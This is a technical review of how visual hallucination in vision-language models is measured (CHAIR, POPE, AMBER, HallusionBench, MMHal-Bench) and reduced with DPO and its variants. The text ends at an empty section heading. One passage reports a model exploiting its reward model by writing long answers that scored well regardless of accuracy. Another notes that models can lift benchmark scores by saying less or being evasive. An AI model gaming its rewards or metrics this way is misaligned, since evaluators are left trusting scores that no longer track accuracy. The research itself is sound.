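# Reducing visual hallucination in vision-language models with DPO and related preference training

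## Visual hallucination and how it is measured

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that takes images and text as input and writes text in reply. People use LVLMs to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about a scene. Visual hallucination is text in a model's answer that the input image contradicts or does not support, such as a mention of a fork on a table that has none, or a description of a red cup as blue. It does the most harm when the reader cannot check the image. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) pointed to visually impaired users, many of whom value a correct caption over a complete one.

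Since 2023, many research groups have tried to reduce hallucination through preference training. They take pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, with one marked as better, and train the model to favour the better one, mostly using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their evidence of success comes largely from half a dozen benchmarks, which count different things. A model can improve its score on some of them simply by writing less.

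### How an LVLM turns a picture into words

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du et al., 2023) divides an LVLM into a vision encoder, a language model and an alignment network that connects them. Most of the training studies test their methods on small versions of LLaVA, an open model family with this structure. LLaVA's vision encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP cuts the picture into squares 14 pixels wide, so a picture of 336 × 336 pixels yields 24 × 24 = 576 squares. For each square, it outputs a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the square and its surroundings contain.

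The language model already has a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The alignment network converts CLIP's vectors into vectors of the same kind. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used a single linear layer for this, which amounts to multiplying each square's vector by a matrix. The language model then processes the 576 visual tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence.

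The answer appears one token at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and whatever it has written so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The log-probability of a whole answer *y* is therefore a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here *x* stands for the image and the question together, $y_i$ for the *i*-th token of the answer, and $y_{<i}$ for the tokens before it. Each token's probability is conditioned on both the image and the text. The formula does not fix how much each contributes, so the preceding words alone can make a token almost certain.

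### The language prior

A model's language prior is what it would output from the text alone. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) associate this prior with two failures: answering a question about a picture from the question alone, and hallucinating content that the text makes likely.

Rohrbach and colleagues observed the second failure in captioning models older than LVLMs. One model captioned a photograph "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork," though the photograph showed no fork. A separate classifier that received only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. A separate language model that received only the preceding words ranked "fork" first, then "spoon" and "bowl", so the mistake came from the wording of the caption. The captioning models in the study that hallucinated more also tended to make mistakes of this text-driven kind.

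LVLMs show a similar pattern. Li and colleagues examined the objects that four LVLMs hallucinated on images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked 80 kinds of object. Between 42% and 55% of the hallucinated objects were among COCO's ten most frequent. In images with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

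The training history helps explain why the prior is strong. Sun and colleagues note that LLaVA learned from about 150,000 synthetic conversations about images, while one text-only instruction collection holds over 100 million examples. They also blame imitation, because the people or models that write the training answers do not know what the LVLM can make out in the picture. An answer may therefore include details the LVLM cannot see, and learning to reproduce them teaches it to guess. A wrong word also becomes part of the input for every later word. In *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that hallucinated objects cluster in the middle and later parts of a description, and suggest that errors accumulate.

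Researchers instead want visual grounding, which means that what the model writes depends in the right way on what the image shows. A correct answer does not prove that the model is grounded. A model asked the color of a banana may answer "yellow" without using the image, in which case it would also answer "yellow" for a green banana.

### One picture, three errors

Suppose a photograph shows a bowl of broccoli and carrots on a table, with a red cup to the left of the bowl and a chair behind the table. An LVLM writes, "On a table, a blue cup stands to the right of a bowl of broccoli and carrots, next to a fork." The fork is a wrong object, "blue" is a wrong attribute, and "to the right of" is a wrong relation.

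Benchmarks focus mostly on objects, but objects account for less than half of hallucinations. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct the false passages in an LVLM's answers to about 1,400 prompts. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, positions 20.3%, numbers 16.5%, attributes such as colour 10.0% and actions 5.3%, with the rest miscellaneous.

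### Counting objects in descriptions: CHAIR, Object HalBench and AMBER

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed the oldest measure still in general use, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has a version for single objects and a version for whole captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

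A program converts each word of the caption to the singular, maps synonyms to COCO's 80 object names ("player" becomes "person") and compares the result with a list of objects known to be in the image. That list combines COCO's labels with objects from human-written captions, because each source misses some objects. In the original paper's example, a model describes a woman on a cell phone "sitting on a *bench*", but the image has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is therefore hallucinated, so CHAIR_i is 0.33.

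Coverage is the share of the objects in an image that a description mentions. It measures completeness, which CHAIR does not. The photograph of the table contains six objects (table, bowl, broccoli, carrot, cup, chair), and two captions for it score as follows.

| Caption | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated | CHAIR_i | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On a table, a blue cup stands to the right of a bowl of broccoli and carrots, next to a fork." | 6 | 1 (fork) | 1/6 = 17% | 5/6 = 83% |
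| "A bowl of broccoli on a table." | 3 | 0 | 0/3 = 0% | 3/6 = 50% |

The short caption has a perfect CHAIR score but leaves out half the scene. Correcting the cup's colour and position in the long caption would change neither number.

Caption length has a large effect. When Li and colleagues changed the instruction from "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", LLaVA's captions grew by about 40%, and the share with a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A CHAIR score therefore means little without the prompt and length limit used. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) follows an earlier set-up for LVLMs, with 500 random images from COCO's validation set and up to 512 new tokens per description.

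Object HalBench, as most training papers use it, is CHAIR with a fixed procedure. Yu and colleagues drew 300 COCO validation images, used eight prompts asking for a detailed description, and had ChatGPT extract the objects from each answer, which they found more accurate than word matching. The response-level rate is the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated object, counting only answers that mention a COCO object. The mention-level rate is the percentage of all object mentions that are hallucinated. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 with image input, had a response-level rate of 13.6% and a mention-level rate of 7.3%, compared with 46.3% and 22.6% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

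The benchmark inherits the list of 80 objects, so it misses invented objects outside that list, such as a candle or curtain. It also has no coverage score, so a model can improve its results merely by saying less. The extraction step adds some noise, and there may be other sources of differences between papers. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 twice in one table, once with results from its own run and once with figures from other work. The response-level rates nearly agree, at 54.7% and 53.6%, but the mention-level rates are 15.9% and 25.2%. This nine-point gap for the same model is larger than many of the improvements that training papers report, so mention-level rates are best compared only within a single set of runs.

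AMBER widens the object list and adds coverage. Its 1,004 images carry annotations for 337 kinds of object, and its describing part consists of one prompt, "Describe this image." A language toolkit picks out the nouns, and four scores follow:

- CHAIR, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, averaged over answers;
- Cover, the coverage defined above;
- Hal, the share of answers with any hallucinated object;
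- Cog, the "cognition" score, which uses a second list that annotators wrote for each image, of absent objects that the scene might lead a model to imagine. Cog is the share of mentioned objects that come from this list.

If the list for the table photograph contained fork, knife and person, the long caption would have a Cog of 1/6. Of the metrics in these benchmarks, Cog comes closest to directly measuring scene-driven guessing.

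Reporting all four metrics matters because they can rank models differently. In the AMBER study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL, an open model from Alibaba (4.6% against 5.5%), but a higher Hal (30.7% against 23.6%). GPT-4V also covered more of the objects (67.1% against 49.4%). An answer that names more objects has more chances to contain at least one mistake, even if each mention is more reliable.

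Some of AMBER's errors are linguistic. The toolkit may read "orange" as a fruit when it is a colour, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucinated object. AMBER's lists are also finite, and its list of objects that models are likely to hallucinate will miss rarer ones. AMBER tests attributes and relations only in its yes/no part, so they do not affect the scores for descriptions.

### Yes/no questions: AMBER's second part, POPE and HallusionBench

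AMBER's yes/no part has 14,216 questions: 4,924 on whether an object exists, 7,628 on attributes (state, number and action) and 1,664 on relations. Accuracy covers all the questions, while precision and recall cover only those whose true answer is "no". On F1, which combines precision and recall, GPT-4V scored 94.5 for existence, 82.2 for attributes and 83.2 for relations, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 83.3, 64.6 and 65.6. Both models did better on existence than on the other two categories, but two details of the design make the size of the gap hard to interpret. Every existence question has the answer "no", so a model that always answers "no" gets them all right. The relation questions ask only whether two objects touch, so the misplaced cup in the example would not count as an error.

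POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from Li and colleagues, is older and simpler. It consists of questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?" about 500 COCO images. Each image has six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways. Random sampling picks any absent object, popular sampling picks those most frequent in the whole collection, and adversarial sampling, which is designed to test the language prior, picks those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Early LVLMs did badly even with random sampling. For example, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 96% of the questions and so got 53% right.

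A yes/no format avoids the problem of caption length, but it cannot test what a model includes unprompted in a long description. Sun and colleagues found that a model's yes/no answers sometimes contradict its own description of the picture. POPE also tests only whether objects are present, and only for the same 80 objects.

POPE's labels are a more serious weakness. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-label all 500 images. Of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% were labeled wrongly and 13.8% had no clear answer. For instance, a scooter was counted as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Of the questions labeled "no", 1.7% were labeled wrongly and 4.3% had no clear answer. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1.

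Good models can now be marked wrong more often because of bad labels than because of real mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) examined 234 answers that POPE marks as wrong and found that 137 were right under corrected labels, 41 were answers to ambiguous questions, and 56 were real mistakes. This may be why POPE scores have nearly stopped improving. On the adversarial questions, *SHIELD* (2025) reports 85.3% for Qwen2-VL, 85.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 86.2% for Qwen3-VL, so three generations of models of similar size differ by less than a percentage point. More accurate labels are possible, since an audit for *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, found that 95.3% of its "present" labels and 99.1% of its "absent" labels were valid.

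*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing grounding itself. It contains 165 original images, many of them charts, maps, tables and optical illusions, and 181 versions edited by flipping, masking, recolouring or changing text and objects. It asks 1,129 yes/no questions based on these images, some of them without showing an image.

A model can answer a question such as "Is New Mexico state larger than Texas state?" from memory, but an edited picture can contradict the remembered answer. The strictest score, question-pair accuracy, gives credit only if the model answers the same question correctly for every version of the image. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer each time, so it fails whenever the edit changes the correct answer. GPT-4V scored 31.4%, and every other model tested scored below 16%. Guan and colleagues use the control pairs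 to separate "language hallucination", a conclusion drawn without the visual input, from "visual illusion", a misreading of it.

Blind guessing already earns 50% on single questions. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, ran three small models on the 951 questions that have images, once with the image and once without. The image did not improve average accuracy on about 24% of these questions, compared with 18.5% expected by chance. They add that their method loses calibration on yes/no formats, so the excess is only suggestive. The choice of images is another limitation. A failure on an edited chart may reflect poor chart reading, and it is weak evidence of whether the same model invents objects in everyday photographs.

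### Open questions and a judge: MMHal-Bench

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench to test models on realistic, open-ended questions. It has 96 image-question pairs, twelve for each of eight types: attributes, absent objects, comparison, counting, spatial relations, environment, whole-scene description and a mixed "other" category. They chose questions on which an early 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model hallucinated. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, and an answer graded below 3 counts as a hallucination.

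The judge relies on a list of object names and a human-written reference answer, without the image itself. Sun and colleagues report that it agreed with people in 94% of cases for two models. Yu and colleagues later found it unreliable because the text annotations are incomplete, and had people judge hallucination instead. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) reports disagreement with the score in about 20% of the cases checked by hand, with errors in both directions. OpenAI has also deprecated the original judge, gpt-4-0314, and *SHIELD* regraded its baseline with a newer GPT-4, so scores from different years may come from different judges.

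The scale gives a 3 to an uninformative answer without hallucination and a 2 to a very informative answer with one false detail, so training can raise a model's score by making its answers more evasive. Because the average score combines informativeness with truthfulness, it can also rise when hallucination does not fall. When Sun and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on human preferences, its score rose from 2.43 to 2.53, and its hallucination rate also rose, from 55% to 57%.

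Neither change means much because the test has only 96 questions. Each question is worth about one percentage point, and at a rate near 55%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly ten points either way.

### How often strong models still hallucinate

In late 2023, Yu and colleagues had people check GPT-4V's answers to 146 prompts and found hallucinations in 45.9% of the answers. The rates below come from other tests, so they don't form a trend with that figure, but they show that the problem has persisted through several generations of models.

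*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), from August, gives overall rates of 27.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 32.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both of which have since had successors. These totals include failures to refuse and errors of knowledge. The categories closest to visual hallucination in the narrow sense are more telling:

| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
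|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.5% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.0% | 26.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.5% | 27.8% | 27.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, makes fewer existence errors here than either of the large commercial models, so general capability evidently does not eliminate hallucination. Both commercial models do worst on relations, which CHAIR, Object HalBench and POPE do not test.

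*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), which tests models including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini, finds more hallucination when the input contains a long conversation history. With no history, the hallucination rate is 21% to 25% per turn after the opening turns. Larger models described richer content but were no more faithful to the image.

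Handling several images at once is even harder. In the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), 29 models averaged 36.1% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 64.4%.

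## How DPO learns from a pair of answers

Each preference pair consists of a better answer (the chosen answer) and a worse one (the rejected answer). DPO trains an LVLM directly on these pairs. It simplifies an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the step that reduces computation also causes DPO's best-known failure.

### RLHF for LVLMs

Sun and colleagues adapted RLHF to LVLMs in 2023 and called the result LLaVA-RLHF. They fine-tuned LLaVA on example conversations, sampled alternative answers from the fine-tuned model, and collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000. Crowdworkers picked the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither contained any.

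With these comparisons they trained a reward model, a copy of the LVLM altered to output a single number for a whole answer. Training minimised the following loss, where $x$ is the image and question, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

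In the last stage, the LVLM answered about 70,000 further prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the LVLM to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.

The LVLM learned to exploit the reward model. Sun and colleagues had built the reward model from an LVLM that misread images, so it missed some hallucinations, and it scored longer answers well whether or not they were accurate. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this standard RLHF raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, from 86.3 to 93.4, but the MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8 out of 6. Sun and colleagues then gave the reward model human-written captions of each image and added penalties for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution. MMHal-Bench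 rose to 2.1, a small gain on a test of 96 questions, while F1 on POPE fell from 82.7 to 81.5.

The procedure also takes a lot of memory and compute. It keeps four models in memory: the LVLM being trained, a frozen copy of the original LVLM, the reward model, and a "value" model that PPO uses to predict rewards. The LVLM also has to generate new answers throughout training. DPO needs only the first two models and a fixed set of answer pairs.

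### The best policy for a given reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the objective that RLHF already used. The model in training is the policy, $\pi_\theta$, and the frozen copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

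The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy favours answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing answers unlike any that the reward model was trained to score, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

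This problem has an exact solution. Writing out the KL term and dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the partition function, the sum we divide by to make the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

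For example, suppose the question "What colour is the cup?" had only two possible answers. The reference model gives "red" a probability of 40% and "blue" 60%, the reward is 0.1 for "red" and 0 for "blue", and β is 0.1. The weights are 0.4 × e = 1.087 for "red" and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "blue", so Z is 1.687. Dividing each weight by Z gives the best policy's probabilities, which are 64.4% for "red" and 35.6% for "blue".

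The policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and rescales them, so an answer with almost no probability under the reference model stays improbable unless its reward is very large. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) argues that the KL term hinders learning from answers from outside the model, which matters when choosing training pairs.

If there were only two possible answers, computing Z would take one addition. But Z sums over every possible text, and a real answer may run to dozens of tokens, each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. That sum is too large to compute, so the formula for $\pi^*$ is of little direct use in training.

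### Why the partition function cancels

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term, the implicit reward, is β times the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. In the cup example, it is 0.048 for "red" and −0.052 for "blue". Adding β log Z = 0.052 to both recovers the original rewards of 0.1 and 0.

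The next ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so subtracting one from the other removes it. The difference depends only on the probabilities that the two models give to the two answers, which are easy to compute.

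The cancellation requires the same $x$ on both sides. For an LVLM, $x$ includes the image. In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) give an early LVLM version of the loss that conditions both answers on the image. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* that the terms no longer cancel if the two sides have different images. Methods that train on contrasts between images therefore have to handle the terms that remain.

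### The loss and its gradient

Putting the policy in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, now computed with the policy. The expression inside σ is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss in RLHF, but DPO computes the rewards from the policy's own probabilities.

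For each pair, the training program feeds the image, the question and the chosen answer to the policy and adds up the log probabilities the policy assigns to the answer's tokens. It does the same for the rejected answer, then repeats both calculations with the reference model. The margin is calculated from these four sums. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693.

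The gradient, which determines how training changes the policy, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(−margin) sets the strength of this push. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round, and shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues tried an "unlikelihood" method, which raises one answer and lowers the other without this weighting, the model's summaries degenerated into long strings of the word "when".

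Because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, each gradient in the brackets is a sum too:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The update multiplies every token's term by the same factor, β σ(−margin). If the chosen answer has "a red cup" where the rejected one has "a blue cup", the update gives "red" the same weight as "a", even though the colour made the answer better.

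### How the loss can fall while the chosen answer gets less likely

The margin measures only a difference. Take β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO code and a common choice for LVLMs. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, and training moves them to −42 and −50. The implicit rewards are

- 0.1 × (−42 − (−40)) = −0.2 for the chosen answer,
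- 0.1 × (−50 − (−38)) = −1.2 for the rejected answer.

The margin is −0.2 − (−1.2) = 1.0, and the loss that DPO minimises falls from 0.693 to 0.313. The policy used to favour the rejected answer and now strongly favours the chosen one, even though the chosen answer is e² ≈ 7.4 times less probable than before.

How much this matters depends on which tokens lose probability. A loss spread evenly over 50 tokens lowers the typical token's probability from about 45% to 43%, which would hardly be noticeable. The same loss concentrated on the word "red" would cut that word's probability from, say, 74% to 10%.

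The loss does not discourage this. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence* (2026), a study of models that read pathology slides, notes that shifting both log-likelihoods by the same amount leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Log-probabilities of −35 and −43, −42 and −50, or −90 and −98 would all give a loss of 0.313.

The problem could not arise in the two-answer cup example, because making "blue" less likely makes "red" more likely. A real model can give many other answers, and one training pair does not determine which of them become more likely.

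Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement. The loss goes down, but the average log-probability of the chosen answers ends up lower than before training. They studied text-only models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" also cut the probability of "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". The drop is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends on what replaces the chosen answer.

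Razin and colleagues attribute the drop in the chosen answer's probability to its similarity to the rejected answer. When each answer is a single token, training moves the model's internal state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" have much in common, so the subtraction removes most of their shared meaning, and moving in the remaining direction can make an unrelated or opposite word more likely. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues found that the chosen answer's probability tends to fall more when the model represents the two answers in similar ways.

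This is a problem for hallucination training, where the two answers are often nearly identical. Consider "On a table, a red cup stands to the left of a bowl" and "On a table, a blue cup stands to the right of a bowl". The answers are the same until the colour, so the gradients for those first words cancel exactly. The later words "cup stands to the" also appear in both answers, but after different colours. The update raises their probability in the chosen answer and lowers it in the rejected one. Because the two contexts are so similar, lowering the probability of these words in the rejected answer can also lower it in the chosen one.

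### Falling likelihood in multimodal training

In language models, DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero. This was well known by 2026, when *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* listed eleven papers on it. For LVLMs, Wang and colleagues reported in their MDPO paper that the chosen answer often becomes less likely during training.

*LeanPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked the likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers during DPO training of LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about video. Both answers lost probability, more sharply than in a comparison run with the text-only Llama-3-8B, and the implicit reward of the chosen answer also fell. The researchers suggest that the redundancy of video makes displacement worse. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the two runs used different models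 as well as different kinds of input. Their remedy drops the reference model and uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward. They also introduced a new way of generating pairs, so it is harder to attribute the improvement to the reward alone.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements for image models in *ACPO*. They trained InternVL3, an open LVLM, on about 320,000 proprietary preference pairs. With DPO, the 14-billion-parameter model's implicit reward for the chosen answers rose at first, then fell to about +2, while its reward for the rejected answers fell to −25. The POPE score also worsened, from 88.48 before training to 86.89 after.

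They describe this as a collapse in which the model abandons visual evidence for its language prior, but the measured change is milder. An implicit reward of +2 is still positive, so the chosen answers had lost only part of an earlier gain and remained more probable than under the reference model. By Razin and colleagues' definition, there was no displacement on average. The partial loss may cause some harm, but a lower POPE score does not show that it does, and Huang and colleagues illustrate the link to visual attention mainly with one representative case.

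### The anchor loss

Wang and colleagues introduced a remedy for LVLMs as part of MDPO. They add a second loss that concerns the chosen answer alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \delta\big)$$

The constant δ is the level that the implicit reward should exceed. It is set to 0, so the chosen answer should be more probable under the trained model than under the reference model. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026) uses the same term, also with δ = 0, for models that take audio input.

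The worked example shows the effect. Its last row adds an alternative with the same margin in which the chosen answer becomes more probable.

| Log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Chosen answer's implicit reward | Margin | DPO loss | Anchor loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40, −38 (start) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| −42, −50 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.798 | 1.111 |
| −35, −43 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.474 | 0.787 |

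DPO alone gives the last two rows the same loss. With the anchor, the row in which the chosen answer gains probability has a clearly lower loss, but the second row's loss is still lower than at the start. Wang and colleagues write that the anchor "forces" the reward to be positive, but the formula only favors a positive reward, and a large enough gain in the margin can outweigh the anchor.

The anchor's effect is still substantial. At log-probabilities of −42 and −50, the DPO term pushes both answers with a weight of 0.269 (times β). The anchor adds 0.55 for the chosen answer, so the chosen answer is pushed about three times as hard as the rejected one. After the reward passes zero, the anchor keeps raising the chosen answer's probability with decreasing strength, much like ordinary fine-tuning on that answer.

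DPO follows from the Bradley-Terry model, but the anchor does not. The anchor involves only one answer, so there is no second β log Z(x) to cancel the first. Under the formula for the best policy, an answer should gain probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), a kind of average reward over the answers the reference model would write. If both answers in a pair contain hallucinations, and the reference model usually does better than either, then the chosen answer ought to become less likely, even if it has fewer hallucinations than the rejected one. The anchor works against that. Wang and colleagues justify the anchor on the grounds that chosen answers are usually of high quality, so its value depends on the data.

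### What the anchor contributes

Wang and colleagues tested the anchor on Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter LVLM, with 10,000 preference pairs. MDPO also has a term that contrasts images, so there are four combinations:

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, response level |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO + anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO + image contrast | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| All three (MDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0% |

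The anchor helps a little on its own. It lowers the rate of answers with a hallucinated object by 7.3 percentage points when used with the image term, but the image term helps more in either case. Extra anchors that hold down the rejected answer, or the chosen answer paired with a damaged image, brought no clear benefit.

Deng and colleagues found that the anchor mattered more in IC-VCO, their method for training on two images at once. They started from a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA built to handle several images. Removing the anchor lowered the overall score, an average across five benchmarks, from 63.35 to 61.15. The model scored 59.14 before this training, so the anchor accounts for roughly half of the gain. Removing any other component they tested lowered the score by less than 0.7 points.

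The average hides large differences between tests:

| Score | Before training | IC-VCO | IC-VCO without anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, existence | 89.03 | 92.73 | 90.90 |
| AMBER, attributes | 79.97 | 82.24 | 77.81 |
| AMBER, relations | 74.51 | 70.47 | 73.56 |
| CRPE, existence | 92.01 | 94.15 | 89.83 |
| HallusionBench, question pairs | 25.90 | 33.07 | 33.85 |
| BLINK | 45.13 | 49.44 | 46.61 |

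CRPE tests whether a model recognises objects and the relations between them, and BLINK covers 14 visual perception tasks. Training without the anchor lowered the model's scores for attributes on AMBER and objects on CRPE, while training with it improved both. This fits the idea that plain preference training can make a model misperceive things it previously saw correctly.

The result is the opposite on AMBER's relation questions, where the full method scores four points lower than the untrained model. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because only 828 of their 19,453 edited examples concern relations. That may explain why the method gains nothing on relations, but it doesn't explain why removing the anchor recovers three points.

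They attribute the anchor's benefit to preventing the fall in chosen likelihood. The ablation cannot confirm this, because the anchor also provides extra training on good answers, which might help even if the likelihood weren't falling. Razin and colleagues compared similar options in text models trained to refuse unsafe requests, where DPO had reduced Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar answers prevented this damage more effectively than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss. Filtering has a drawback for LVLMs, because near-identical answers are also the ones that isolate a single visual mistake.

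Huang and colleagues intervene on the rejected answer instead. Their method, ACPO, multiplies the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor α between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \alpha\, \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\hat r(y_w) - \tau}{\hat r(y_l)}$$

Here τ is a target margin of 0.1 per token, counted over both answers, so the target for two answers with 200 tokens in total is 20. If their implicit rewards are +10 and −20, α is (10 − 20)/(−20) = 0.5, and the rejected answer is pushed down half as strongly as usual. Training treats α as a constant and limits it to a fixed range. While the margin is below the target, α stays near 1 and the method behaves almost like DPO.

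In the 14-billion-parameter model, ACPO kept the chosen reward near +10 and reached a margin of about 30, slightly above DPO's 27. The POPE score rose to 89.22, 2.3 points above DPO's but only 0.7 above the model's score before training. The two runs had similar margins but different POPE scores, which suggests that the margin alone is a poor measure of progress. Huang and colleagues compared ACPO with five other preference losses but not with DPO with an anchor, so it remains unclear whether ACPO or anchored DPO works better.

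## Where the chosen and rejected answers come from

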